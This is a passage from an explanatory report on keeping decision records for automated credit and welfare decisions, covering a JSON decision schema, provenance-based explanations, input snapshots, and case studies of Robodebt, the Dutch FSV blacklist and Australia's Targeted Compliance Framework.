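Solozobov addresses the scattered logs with the Decision Event Schema, a published JSON format that gathers the facts about a decision in a single record. Solozobov pairs each of the schema's six groups of fields with a way records tend to decay.

| Field group | What it holds | The decay it should resist |
|---|---|---|
| Decision context | Inputs with their sources and versions, the trigger, the software environment | The recorded context loses touch with the actual inputs |
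| Decision logic | Rules evaluated, model output, how they combined, the outcome | The description diverges from the live system |
| Decision boundary | Earlier decisions that fed in, systems that receive the result | Coverage shrinks as connections multiply |
| Quality indicators | Confidence, completeness of data, risk level | Staff drop or weaken quality measures under pressure |
| Human override record | Whether a person changed the outcome, who and why | Overrides become so routine that nobody reviews them |
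| Temporal metadata | Time, sequence number, links that make later changes detectable | The true result arrives long after the decision |

Berg's refusal, with some fields left out, could look like this. The schema calls for a long random identifier, for which D-20417 stands in.

```
{
  "schema_version": "0.3.0",
  "decision_context": {
    "decision_id": "D-20417",
    "decision_type": "credit_scoring",
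    "inputs": [
      { "input_id": "form-7731", "input_source": "applicant",
        "input_value": { "date_of_birth": "1991-04-02",
                         "amount_eur": 8000 } },
      { "input_id": "account-7731", "input_source": "bank",
        "input_value": { "date_of_birth": "1991-04-02" } },
      { "input_id": "file-5590", "input_source": "credit bureau",
        "input_version": "2026-05-12",
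        "input_value": { "date_of_birth": "1968-11-17",
                         "missed_payments": 2 } },
      { "input_id": "threshold", "input_type": "policy",
        "input_version": "12", "input_value": 0.60 }
    ]
  },
  "decision_logic": {
    "logic_type": "hybrid",
    "model_inference": { "model_id": "default-risk",
                         "model_version": "3.2",
                         "prediction": 0.64 },
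    "rule_path": [ { "rule_id": "refuse-above-threshold",
                     "rule_version": "12", "result": "match" } ],
    "combination_method": "cascading",
    "output": "refuse"
  },
  "decision_boundary": {
    "downstream_consumers": [ { "system_id": "letters" },
                              { "system_id": "card-company" } ]
  },
  "decision_quality_indicators": { "decision_risk_level": "high" },
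  "human_override_record": {
    "override_occurred": false,
    "override_actor": { "actor_id": "user-317" }
  },
  "temporal_metadata": {
    "event_timestamp": "2026-05-12T12:02:19Z",
    "sequence_number": 61208,
    "hash_chain": { "previous_hash": "...", "current_hash": "..." },
    "evidence_tier": "full"
  }
}
```

If the bank loads such records into a database, a reviewer can question them. The first query asks where the inputs to this decision came from and whom they describe:

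```
SELECT input_id, input_source, date_of_birth
FROM decision_inputs
WHERE decision_id = 'D-20417';
```

The form and the account history return 2 April 1991, the bureau's file returns 17 November 1968, and the threshold has no date of birth. The second query asks which other decisions used that file:

```
SELECT d.decision_id, d.applicant_date_of_birth, d.output
FROM decisions d
JOIN decision_inputs i ON i.decision_id = d.decision_id
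WHERE i.input_id = 'file-5590';
```

Suppose the query returns three rows. One is the loan decision, and another is an application by the other Anna Berg, born in 1968, whose file it is. The third is a refusal in February to extend the younger woman's overdraft. She had not thought to question that refusal, and no explanation of the loan decision would have revealed it.

### Which fields the bank could leave out

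A valid record can contain much less than this one. The schema requires only ten fields: the schema version, the decision's identifier and type, the type of logic, the output, whether an override occurred, the time, the sequence number, the hash chain and the tier, which is the record's level of detail. A lightweight record has little beyond these fields and takes up about 200 to 500 bytes. A sampled record adds the context and a shortened account of the logic, takes up 2 to 5 kilobytes, and is meant for decisions above a set level of risk or below a set level of confidence. A full record covers all six groups and takes up 5 to 20 kilobytes.

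A lightweight record of Berg's refusal would include the word "refuse" but no score, threshold or credit file, so neither query would find anything. Solozobov recommends at least the middle tier for every decision by a system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and treats the choice of tier as specific to each deployment.

The schema has tiers because it is meant for real-time risk systems, such as those that screen payments for fraud, where keeping full records could slow decisions down. That reason hardly applies to loans or benefits. A bank that decides 5,000 applications a day and keeps 20 kilobytes on each would store 100 megabytes a day, or about 37 gigabytes a year. On the lowest estimate, even the slowest storage method Solozobov considers could take three full records a second, or more than 250,000 a day.

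The rules on human involvement also leave a gap. The record must name the person involved and give a reason if someone overrides the software or if the bank classifies the decision as a human one. But the bank could classify Berg's refusal as a hybrid of model and rules, with no override. The schema would then not require the record to mention user 317, so that entry in the example is voluntary. The bank could close the gap by writing two linked records, one for the software's recommendation and another for the officer's decision.

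By default, the schema replaces personal data with hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. Two different dates of birth would produce two different codes, so a reviewer could detect a mismatch but could not read either date. Solozobov suggests encryption for inputs that an authorised auditor must be able to recover.

Solozobov evaluates the schema analytically, comparing it with more than 25 existing formats and finding that none covers all four layers. The closest, the decision log of a rule engine called OPA, records the policy version, the input and the result, but no details of a model's run and no human override. The schema's good score is unsurprising, because it was built to satisfy the comparison's criteria, which come from Solozobov's earlier work. The speed estimates extrapolate from other people's tests of much smaller records, and Solozobov plans to benchmark an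 implementation but has not yet done so. The paper reports no deployment, and nobody has tested whether a reviewer can reconstruct a contested decision from these records.

Solozobov also assessed how well the schema fits different kinds of system. A system that only applies fixed rules fills five of the six groups because of how it is built. The companion paper rates the fit as partial for systems that combine models with rules and minimal for those that rely on a model alone. It also finds that the schema's assumptions do not hold for software agents, which delegate tasks to one another. Solozobov accepts that staff can come to fill in the fields as a ritual, which the design can make less likely but not rule out.

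### Explanations generated from provenance

Berg is unlikely to write database queries, and a full provenance graph would give her too much detail. Huynh, Moreau and colleagues have built software that turns such graphs into sentences. For *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (2020), they worked for three months with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, on a fictitious lender. The lender's software automatically rejects an application if the estimated probability of default is above 50 per cent, approves it if the probability is 20 per cent or less, and sends anything in between to a loan officer.

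The team adapted the software to record the provenance of every step in PROV, then wrote templates that each pair a query with a sentence containing blanks. If an applicant asks whether a machine alone made the decision, the query searches the provenance graph for a review by a human officer. The software fills the blanks with the officer's identifier and the items the officer used, and a language generator completes the sentence using fixed grammatical rules.

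One application in the demonstration was for 35,000 dollars over 60 months. The software estimated the probability of default at about 35 per cent and recommended approval, but the officer rejected the application. The graph links the rejection to the application, the credit history, a credit score, the recommendation and the lender's review policy. It does not record why the officer departed from the recommendation.

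The researchers also simulated the officer's decision to keep the demonstration simple, yet the graph labels the reviewer as a person and the review as led by a human. That was harmless in a demonstration, but it shows that such a label is weak evidence that a person reviewed the decision. Huynh and colleagues ask how anyone could tell from provenance whether human involvement was meaningful.

They had identified 13 kinds of explanation that data protection law might call for, and the software supported eight, including the source of the data and who was responsible for what. They left out three on fairness and bias because neither has an agreed definition. Two others, on how the lender chose its threshold and how often it rechecked the system, need records of human processes outside the software. They didn't test whether applicants could understand the explanations.

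Whether Berg could spot the error would depend on what the templates included. A sentence stating that her credit history came from the bureau would be true but wouldn't reveal the error. If the template also included the date of birth in the file, she would notice the error at once.

The group then developed a general method, described in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022). Legal or business experts first list the explanations that an organisation owes people, with an example of each. Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues (2022) provide a taxonomy for this step. Engineers then decide what provenance those explanations need, write the queries and sentence plans, and set up a service that runs beside the main application. Finally, the people concerned judge the results.

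A bank can use the service without rebuilding its software around PROV. Engineers write provenance templates with blanks for details such as the identities of a credit record and its provider. Whenever the application makes a decision, it sends the values for these blanks to the service, which assembles the graph only if someone asks for an explanation.

The researchers tried the engineering steps on credit card applications and the allocation of school places. They worked with a credit rating agency and a local education authority, but simulated both decision processes because the partners could not share personal data. King's College London's demonstration website, *Provenance-based Explanations for Automated Decisions*, presents both cases and the earlier loan example.

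The school case took about 3.2 person-days for 12 sentences, or two hours a sentence. The credit card case took 29.6 person-days for 34 sentences, though this includes some of the work of building the service. The researchers estimated these times from the dates of file changes and the share of the week each engineer spent on the project. All three engineers co-wrote the paper, and the times exclude the legal analysis and connecting the service to a real application. The figures show that the method can take experts little work once the service exists, but a bank new to it should expect more work.

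In a footnote, the paper reports interviews and focus groups with eight people from the rating agency and four from a school admissions team. The participants were overwhelmingly positive about the usefulness of the explanations, but they worked for organisations that issue or support such decisions. A refused applicant might judge the explanations differently.

The engineers also had to revise their work 13 times, sometimes because an explanation needed data that their provenance templates had not captured. During development they could add the missing item and rerun the case. A bank that finds such a gap after a complaint can fix it only for future applicants.

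### Where the chain stops

Berg's graph represents all of the model's work as a single activity. A reviewer can see which features went in and that 0.64 came out, but not why the model produced 0.64. The loan demonstration and Solozobov's schema have the same limit. For a machine-learning model, Solozobov's schema records the inputs, version, output and confidence, and whether a person stepped in, but leaves the reasoning inside the model to other methods.

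The limit affects even modest claims about data. Huynh and colleagues could show that their software never received certain items. For the items it did receive, provenance establishes what they call "syntactic usage", meaning that the data entered the process and may or may not have influenced the outcome. They suggest calculating how much each input contributed. The bank could do this with the SHAP method and store the result as another entity in the graph. Berg's record would then include the 0.25 that the missed payments added to her score, next to the file they came from.

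The chain also breaks where a supplier keeps no record of its steps. The bureau sent the bank file 5590, but the bank cannot see why the bureau chose it. The bureau may have matched files by name and town alone, or an employee may have merged two women's files years ago. If the bureau kept no record of the match, the bank can still correct Berg's decision, because the date of birth proves the error. But nobody could then establish how the error arose or how many other people have been assigned a stranger's file.

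Singh and colleagues suggest that organisations could demand provenance records from each other by contract. This raises questions about who may search the other's records, how long each must keep them and how to reconcile two formats. Suppliers also have a conflict of interest, because their own records may be the evidence that makes them liable. But the records can also clear a supplier that did nothing wrong, which gives careful suppliers some reason to keep them.

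Little is known about how often provenance chains break in practice. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examines the social network's recommendation software, earlier research describes what should be traceable but does not map where provenance fails in a large recommender in use. The loan demonstration could not fill this gap for lending because its authors controlled every part of the process.

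A bank can still protect itself by keeping a copy of the request it sent as well as the file it received. If the request gave Berg's date of birth as 1991 and the bureau returned a file for someone born in 1968, the bureau made the wrong match and the bank failed to check it. If the request contained only a name, the bank had not given the bureau enough information to tell the two women apart.

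## Input data as the system saw them

By August, Anna Berg's bank has corrected its database, and her entry now contains her own credit file, with no missed payments. An ombudsman who runs the bank's model on that entry gets a score of 0.35 and can't see why the bank refused her. To explain the refusal, the ombudsman needs a snapshot, a stored copy of the exact input values the system used when it made the decision.

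A snapshot also differs from the source document. Suppose Berg's payslip gave her monthly income as 2,600 euros, a clerk typed 2,060, and the bank fixed the entry in June. The payslip and the current entry now agree, and only the snapshot shows that the model used 2,060. But the ombudsman also needs the payslip, because the snapshot doesn't show that 2,060 was a typing error.

The bank has to take the snapshot at the point where its software passes the values to the model. A nightly copy of the database might include a correction made after the decision. A copy of the bureau's file taken earlier would not show the values the software produced from it.

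### What to store for each input

A value means little without a record of where it came from. The table shows what the bank might store for three of Berg's inputs.

| | Missed payments | Years at current address | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value used | 2 | 4 | Tenant |
| Source | Bureau file 5590 | None; she left the field blank | Her account history |
| Time obtained | 12 May, 14:01:52 | Not applicable | 12 May, 14:01:53 |
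| Period described | May 2024 to May 2026 | Not applicable | February to April 2026 |
| Transformation | Count of payments over 30 days late | Median of past applicants entered | Monthly payment to a letting agent counted as rent |
| Status | Reported by the bureau | Missing, then filled | Inferred |

The last row matters because all three values look equally reliable once they reach the model. A value is missing if none arrived, even if the software then filled one in. If the software enters 0 when an applicant has no credit history, for instance, a reviewer can't distinguish her from someone who has always paid on time. An estimated value is an approximation of the quantity the decision needs, such as a month's income calculated from a year's. An inferred value is a conclusion about one fact drawn from another, and it can be wrong. Berg, for example, might be paying the letting agent for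 her son's flat.

The bank may obtain a value years after the period it describes, so the record needs both the date and the period. If the input is itself a score from another company, the bank can store the score and its date, but may not have the inputs used to calculate it. The Dun and Bradstreet case before the EU's Court of Justice concerned how much an applicant can demand to know about those inputs.

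### Copies or references

The bank could store the values with each decision. It could also store only a reference, such as a file number and a time, and look up the values if someone complains. A reference works only if the database keeps old versions of its entries and can answer questions about a past date. In a database with this feature, the query might be:

```
SELECT missed_payments
FROM credit_files
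  FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF TIMESTAMP '2026-05-12 14:01:55'
WHERE file_number = '5590';
```

A reviewer asking about a past date may want to know what the database held then or what is now believed to have been true then. Suppose an applicant paid off an old debt on 3 May, the bank refused her on 12 May, and the lender reported the repayment on 20 May. The snapshot of the database on 12 May shows the debt as unpaid, but the current records show that she had already paid it by then. Comparing the two shows that the snapshot was out of date. A reviewer can recover both versions only if the database stores two dates for each fact, the date it became true and the date somebody entered it.

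A reference to a database entry fails when the database's owner overwrites or deletes the entry, moves to a new system without its history, or changes what a code means. References are especially risky when the owner is another company. Even within one organisation, looking everything up later can be difficult. Accountancy Vanmorgen's *IBTD ziet knelpunten bij rechtsbescherming rond Belastingdienst en Douane* (2026) reports on an inspectorate's study of five complex Dutch tax cases, in which a complete file was hard to assemble because the information came from several systems and departments.

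Full copies avoid these problems but create more places from which personal data can leak. They must also keep the original values, including errors, after a correction, so the bank has to stop anyone from using them as current data. For loans and benefits, the values that enter the model are usually small enough to copy in full. References are better for large items, such as scanned documents, if the bank controls the archive and keeps it at least as long as the decision record.

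### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the harm that can result when an organisation treats an estimate as a fact. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the government used tax data to look for people it had supposedly overpaid in benefits. According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), it unlawfully asserted debts of at least 1.763 billion dollars against about 433,000 people and recovered about 751 million dollars. The judgment approved 475 million dollars in compensation.

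Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office had totals that employers reported for a year or part of one. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), which both sides signed in an earlier case, describes how the department used these totals. It first multiplied a person's annual earnings by the share of the year spent on benefits and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the figures differed, it sent the person a letter. If the person did not respond within 28 days, a compliance officer spread the earnings evenly over the period of employment and recalculated the benefit for each fortnight.

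Suppose someone earns 1,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights from July to December and then has no work for the next 13. She claims benefits only from January and truthfully reports no income. Her employer keeps her on its books as a casual worker, so the tax data show 13,000 dollars for a full year of employment.

| | July to December | January to June | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $0 | $13,000 in total |
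| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $500 | $500 | $13,000 in total |
| Income she reported while on benefits | No claim | $0 | $0 |
| Apparent unreported income | No claim | $500 × 13 | $6,500 |

The department's initial comparison would flag her, because half of 13,000 dollars is 6,500 and she reported nothing. Suppose that, under a simplified rule that is not the Australian one, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100 dollars a fortnight. An averaged income of 500 dollars a fortnight would reduce her benefit by 200, so over 13 fortnights she would appear to owe 2,600 dollars, although she owes nothing. The department could add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the demand to 2,860 dollars.

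Checking the dates of employment could expose the mistake, but checking the total would not, because both rows of earnings add up to 13,000. If the employer had given December as the end of the job, the averaging would have put all the income in the correct half of the year.

### What people had to prove

According to the agreed facts, Deanna Amato worked at a café in Melbourne and began a full-time course in February 2012. She received a student benefit called Austudy and reported her fortnightly earnings. In 2017 the department obtained her tax data for the year to June 2012, which showed an income of 24,811 dollars. It divided this by 366 days and multiplied the result by 14 to get 949.05 dollars a fortnight. It then used that figure in place of the income she had reported for every fortnight under review. In March 2018 it demanded 2,924.28 dollars plus a penalty.

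This method works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, as the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford points out in Austaxpolicy.

The department's instructions told officers to use "suitable information", which could include averaged tax data but did not include the income a person had reported at the time, unless somebody had verified it. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), which set out Amato's case, people therefore had to produce documents or other verifiable information about particular fortnights, often from years before, to show they had been entitled to the money. It would not have been enough to say that they had reported correctly and that an average proved nothing.

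The department sent its letters to an old address, so Amato had no chance to respond before the government took $1,709.87 from her tax refund. She learned of the debt afterwards, in January 2019, from her accountant. When she complained, an officer checked the calculation and found that it included a fortnight for which she had received no benefit. The officer removed that fortnight but left the averaged income in place for the rest.

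After she sued, the department used its legal powers to request records from her employer and her bank. Both answered within two weeks. The records showed that the department had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $482.83 in another.

In November 2019 the Federal Court declared the demand unlawful in orders to which the government agreed. The court found "no probative material" to support the assumption that she had earned the same amount every fortnight, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, later examined how the method came into use. In the preface to its findings, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner calls income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable".

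### What marking the estimate would have changed

A record of one of Amato's fortnights, with the estimate marked, might have looked like this:

```
input:              income for 4 to 17 April 2012
value used:         $949.05
status:             estimated
source:             tax office total, $24,811
time obtained:      21 August 2017
period described:   1 July 2011 to 30 June 2012
transformation:     total / 366 * 14
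assumption:         equal earnings on every day of the year
evidence for this:  none
value replaced:     income she reported in June 2012
```

The department already held most of this. It prepared a schedule for Amato's debt that listed her declared income and the averaged figure for each fortnight, and an officer noted the use of tax data. But its procedure treated the averaged figure as her actual income. The line giving the evidence for that assumption would have shown Amato, or a tribunal, that the claim was weak, and she wouldn't have needed to find old payslips to prove it.

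Marking estimated income would also have let the department find every debt that relied on estimates alone and hold those cases until an employer supplied real figures. In 2020 the government decided to reduce to zero all debts it had raised wholly or partly through averaging, which meant it had to identify them.

Labels probably would not have prevented the scheme. According to Beach, the government persisted despite legal advice that the method was unlawful and numerous tribunal decisions rejecting it. A label has an effect only if a rule limits what officers may do with an estimate, for example by letting it justify an inquiry but not a debt.

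Input data can also contain estimates when the source is a document that looks precise, such as a payslip. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) describes a related practice, income apportionment, which the benefits agency used until 2020 when payslips did not line up with its reporting fortnights. The agency estimated income for each fortnight by spreading the pay across days and fortnights in which the person had not worked. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later found this unlawful.

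### Labels that arrive without their reasons

The Dutch tax administration used a database called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or fraud signalling facility, from November 2013 to February 2020. The country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined a copy, and its *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021) counts 542,284 entries covering at least 244,273 people. Some entries came from police reports or anonymous tips, and others from software that picked out tax returns for checking.

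About 100,000 entries came from older systems, and the administration did not record their origin in a traceable way when it moved them. Many newer entries had no useful source either, because staff had entered "other". Most entries had text in a notes field, but some counter staff could see only whether a person was on the list. In some cases the administration automatically refused people a debt payment plan because they were on the list.

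A snapshot of such a refusal might accurately read "in FSV: yes", but neither the person nor a reviewer could tell from it whether the person was flagged for proven fraud or because of a neighbour's remark about an expensive car. To be useful, the snapshot has to include the entry behind the flag, with its source, its date and whether anyone investigated. If the reason is lost, the record can only give the source as unknown, and the organisation should then have to decide whether it may act on the flag at all.

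The flag could also overstate the evidence. When staff uploaded tax returns in bulk, they ticked the "fraud" box by default. One employee explained that about 80 per cent of the returns they handled needed correction, but accepted that an incorrect return is not necessarily fraudulent. Each tick was an inference about one person from a group of returns, and the database stored it in the same way as an established finding.

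FSV shows the weaknesses of both references and copies. The administration deleted 279,332 entries, 52 per cent of the total, on the day it switched the system off. Its own rules had required it to delete old entries much sooner. Even so, a reviewer following a reference to a deleted entry would have found nothing. The authority could study the deleted entries because a backup existed. Staff had also exported copies of entries to spreadsheets, where colleagues without permission could read them.

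The authority fined the administration 3.7 million euros for its breaches, according to Computable's *AP legt fiscus recordboete op voor zwarte lijst* (2022). People are still trying to find out what the administration held about them. Raad van State's *Minister van Financiën moet nieuw besluit nemen op AVG-verzoek* (2026) announces a ruling on two people who had asked whether they were on its blacklists. The finance minister must decide again, partly because he had not searched the surviving copy in a restricted "data vault".

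### Wrong, out of date or irrelevant

People who dispute an input may be making any of three complaints, and evidence that settles one can be useless for another.

If the complaint is that the value was wrong, the reviewer needs both the snapshot, which shows what the system used, and independent evidence of what was true at the time. For Berg, that evidence is her date of birth, and for Amato, it was her employer's and bank's records.

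When a value was out of date, the reviewer needs to know when the facts changed and when the organisation learned of the change, or should have. Amato's address was right until October 2014, and she had no duty to update it because she was no longer receiving benefits. In October 2017 one of the department's letters came back marked "return to sender", but the department kept writing to the same address. In FSV, two of the three main directorates using the list did not normally record the results of their investigations, so suspicions stayed on it after staff had cleared people. Someone who had been cleared would need the record of the closed investigation, with a date before the decision, and that would be in a different file from the flag.

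More evidence about the facts does not help when the recorded value was accurate but irrelevant to the decision. FSV included about 1,500 victims of fraud, and 45,735 requests for information from other public bodies, such as municipalities checking welfare claims. An entry showing that a municipality had asked about someone could be accurate, so there would be nothing to correct. The person would have to argue that the request had no bearing on a payment plan, and for that she would need the rule behind the refusal and a definition of what the flag covered.

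The grounds for disputing a number can depend on how it is labelled. The figure of 949.05 dollars was correctly calculated as Amato's average for the year, but the year was not the legally relevant period. If theTEXT was instead meant to be her income for a particular fortnight in April 2012, it was wrong. Without a label, she could not have known whether to look for payslips or to challenge the method.

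## The model version, rules and thresholds in force

A snapshot shows the ombudsman which values the bank's software used for Anna Berg on 12 May, but not how the software processed them. That depended on the model, rules and settings in use at that moment. When the ombudsman asks which these were, the bank replies "model version 3.2", which leaves out the rules and settings.

If a supplier retrains the model every quarter but keeps the version name, "3.2" covers several models that might score Berg differently. The name also doesn't reflect changes outside the model. Suppose the bank's engineers changed the feature preparation code in July to count a payment as missed after 60 days instead of 30. The model is still 3.2, but the same credit file may now produce no missed payments instead of two.

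### Identifying the logic that decided a case

Hashes, which Solozobov's schema uses in place of personal data, can also identify an exact file. The widely used SHA-256 gives any file a 64-character code, and changing a single byte of the file produces a completely different code. The bank's software can compute the model file's hash when it loads the model and write that hash into every decision record. A reviewer can later compute the hash of the archived file and check that it matches the one in Berg's record.

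The bank has to keep the model file as well as its hash, because nobody can reconstruct a model from a hash. Two models with different hashes may still behave the same way, because saving a model in another format changes its hash.

The model is only one part of the logic, and each of the others can change separately.

| Part | What the record holds | What could otherwise change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
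| Model | Hash of the file | Someone retrains the model and keeps its name |
| Feature code | Identifier of the exact code version | A payment counts as missed after 60 days, not 30 |
| Rule set | Version and hash | Someone adds a new ground for refusal |
| Threshold | The value and the comparison used | "Above 0.60" becomes "0.60 or above" |
| Settings | A copy of the values | A blank address field becomes 0 instead of the median |
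| Effective dates | When the policy took effect, and when the software began to apply it | A new policy never reaches the software |

The last row needs two dates because the software's setting can differ from the policy. If nobody had entered the credit committee's March increase in the software, Berg's record would show a policy of 0.65 and a live setting of 0.60. With only one date, a reviewer would probably assume that the software followed the policy.

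Each decision record still needs its own identifiers, however, because dates can't replace them. When the bank installs a new model, its servers may switch over one at a time, so two people who apply in the same minute can be assessed by different models.

### The distance from the threshold and the rule that settled the outcome

The record should also give the margin, which is the score minus the threshold, because it helps a reviewer judge which errors could have changed the outcome. Berg's margin is 0.64 − 0.60 = 0.04. The missed payments added 0.25 to her score, far more than the margin, so a dispute about them is worth pursuing. A correction that lowers her score by 0.01 would leave her refused. Contributions such as the 0.25 are only a guide, since her score falls by 0.29 with the right credit file. An exact answer requires running the model again.

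The bank should store the score unrounded. If the rule is "refuse above 0.60", an applicant with a score of 0.6004 is refused, but a rounded record would show 0.60 and the refusal would look like a mistake. Margins between score and threshold are hard to compare across models, because one model's scores may be widely spread while another's are bunched near the threshold.

Stored scores and thresholds also help reviewers find other cases affected by the same error. If the bank discovers in August that it never applied the March policy, it can search for everyone refused since March with a score above 0.60 but no higher than 0.65.

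That search would find the people the mistake could have affected, but some of them may have been ineligible for another reason. If the bank also refused anyone with two missed payments, whatever their score, Berg's refusal would stand under either threshold until somebody corrected her credit file. The record should list every rule that applied and mark the one that settled the outcome. If the software stops at the first rule that matches, the record should show the remaining rules as "not evaluated", since "no match" would wrongly suggest that she had passed them.

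Finally, the record must link each rule to the document that authorizes it and give the date of the version relied on. For the bank's threshold, that document is a committee minute. A public body needs a legal basis for its rules, and the law can change while the software stays the same.

### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in July 2018, is the system of penalties for Australian job seekers who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for it. The benefits agency Services Australia makes many decisions under it, and outside employment service providers make others. About 640,000 people a month were subject to its requirements in late 2024.

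A failure without a valid reason earns a demerit. If someone collects five demerits in six months and Services Australia assesses them as capable of meeting the requirements, they enter the Penalty Zone. There, they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second. After the third, their payment stops, and they have to wait four weeks and reapply. They leave the zone after three months without a failure.

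These thresholds are counts and days rather than model scores, and the software applied several of them incorrectly. DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) lists three defects that affected 1,326 people.

| Defect | Present from | Fixed | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two faults kept people in the Penalty Zone too long | July 2018 | August 2023 | 1,165 |
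| People stayed in the zone after losing a demerit that had helped put them there | The 2023 fix for the first defect | April 2024 | 73 |
| People entered the zone although they no longer had a fifth demerit and an assessment was pending | July 2018 | June 2024 | 88 |

A record of the limit and the actual count could have exposed such errors in individual cases. In the last group, for example, it might have shown "demerits required: 5; demerits held: 4". The count would have to come from the current list of demerits, because software that did not account for the removal would have recorded 5.

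Before the 2023 fix, the time limit in the Penalty Zone was 91 days plus extra days for penalties, investigations and exemptions, so a reviewer would have needed the exit date the system calculated and the reason for each extra day. As part of the fix, DEWR made 91 days an absolute limit.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes another error, in which the system counted a 28-day limit from the wrong date. People with a suspended payment had 28 days to reconnect with employment services, starting when they received notice of that requirement. The system counted from the earlier notice of the original failure, which gave them two fewer days. If the failure notice went out on 1 October and the reconnection notice on 3 October, the system would have cancelled the payment on 29 October instead of 31 October. A record reading "28-day limit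 passed: yes" would have looked correct, so the record also has to name the event that started the 28 days.

### What the Deloitte review found

DEWR commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the system. *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concludes that Deloitte could give no assurance that the framework reliably operates as the law and government policy require. It counts two of the three defects as undetected for over five years. This is too generous to DEWR in one respect, because the Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that the department's IT staff noticed the first defect in April 2020 but misjudged its effect. DEWR attributes the misjudgement to the suspension of job seekers' obligations during the pandemic.

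DEWR gave the reviewers documents listing more than 370 business rules, the instructions that the software applies. The documents did not consistently connect these rules to law or policy. They also mixed rules about people's entitlements with rules that existed only to keep the software working. A reviewer who found one of these rules in a case file could not easily have told which kind it was.

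Deloitte compared 368 of the rules with the law, the policy and the code:

| Result | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear legal or policy basis, and implemented as specified | 83 | 22.6% |
| Only partly implemented or supported | 192 | 52.2% |
| No legal or policy support, or not identifiable in the system | 62 | 16.8% |
| No documents or code to settle the question | 31 | 8.4% |

A rule could fall short because the code implemented it badly, because the documents were missing or because it lacked a legal basis, so these figures do not mean that three-quarters of the rules were unlawful. Deloitte warns that the poor documentation made the comparison partly subjective. But some of the rules that fell short were legal requirements, and in some instances Deloitte found no evidence that anyone was meeting them outside the system.

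To find out how the system had handled a particular person, staff had to reverse engineer it from the code and related records. If the code had changed since the decision, staff might recover the wrong logic, and Deloitte found no reliable version control that would have prevented this. Staff had also written many policy changes directly into the code instead of using the part of the software that held the rules. In such a system, a decision record that gives only the version of the rule set would miss some of the rules, but a hash of the whole installed program would cover them.

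Deloitte concluded that if someone contested a decision, DEWR would have difficulty showing who made it, whether that person had the authority and whether the decision complied with the law. The reviewers received no record of human decision-making, although the law reserved some judgements for the department's secretary or a delegate. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, however, officers at Services Australia did enter in the system whether they accepted a job seeker's excuse. After April 2022, they did not take the next decision that the law required.

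### The law that changed without the system

Until 8 April 2022, the Social Security (Administration) Act required the secretary to reduce or cancel the payment of someone who persistently failed without a reasonable excuse. An amendment that took effect that day changed "must" to "may", so an officer who rejected an excuse also had to consider whether a penalty was the right response. It might not be if, for example, someone had missed a morning appointment but attended later that day.

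The system continued to cancel the payment automatically when an officer recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse. The Ombudsman found these cancellations unlawful. DEWR later counted 985 of them up to July 2024, affecting 964 people.

Both agencies told the Ombudsman that they understood the amendment as supporting existing practice, so they made no changes to processes or software. DEWR's policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. Services Australia did ask about the removal of "must" in April 2021, and described a meeting on its questions as "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR wrote that it understood there were no effects on Services Australia, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. It could not show the Ombudsman any record of how it had reached that view.

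A perfect version history would not have exposed this error. The identifiers of the cancellation logic would have been the same on 7 and 9 April 2022, and the trouble was precisely that nothing had changed. The missing piece was a dated link from the rule to the law. An entry in a register of such links might have looked like this:

```
rule:             cancel payment after third failure in Penalty Zone
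authority:        Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, s 42AF(2)(d)
wording:          "must"
in force from:    1 July 2018
in force until:   7 April 2022
human judgement:  whether there is a reasonable excuse
rule owner:       compliance policy team
last checked:     1 July 2018
```

On 8 April 2022, a search for rules whose legal text had expired would have returned this one. Its owner would have had to decide whether the word "may" allowed automatic cancellation. The owner might still have got the answer wrong, since DEWR knew about the new wording and believed nothing had to change. But the register would have recorded the owner's name and a dated reason, which the Ombudsman could have examined.

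Ordinary software testing would not have helped either. DEWR tested whether the code matched the business rules, so software that correctly applied a cancellation rule would pass even if the rule was unlawful. The Ombudsman could not be satisfied that the tests checked the system against the law.

External lawyers advising on another matter noticed the problem in September 2023. DEWR received draft advice in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning.

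A decision to stop applying a rule also has an effective date, and the software has to implement it. On 24 September 2024, DEWR paused another kind of cancellation, for people who had not reconnected within the time limit. According to Deloitte, the system still cancelled 45 people's payments between October and December. Records of those cases would need to show both the pause and the setting that was still active.

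Deloitte puts the rate of detected errors below 0.01 per cent and considers it too low to justify suspending the whole framework. The rate is low partly because it measures known victims as a share of the whole caseload, most of whom faced no penalty at any given time. It also leaves out the 964 people whose payments were stopped unlawfully. The error affected every cancellation in that category for more than two years.

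### How far the Deloitte report can be trusted

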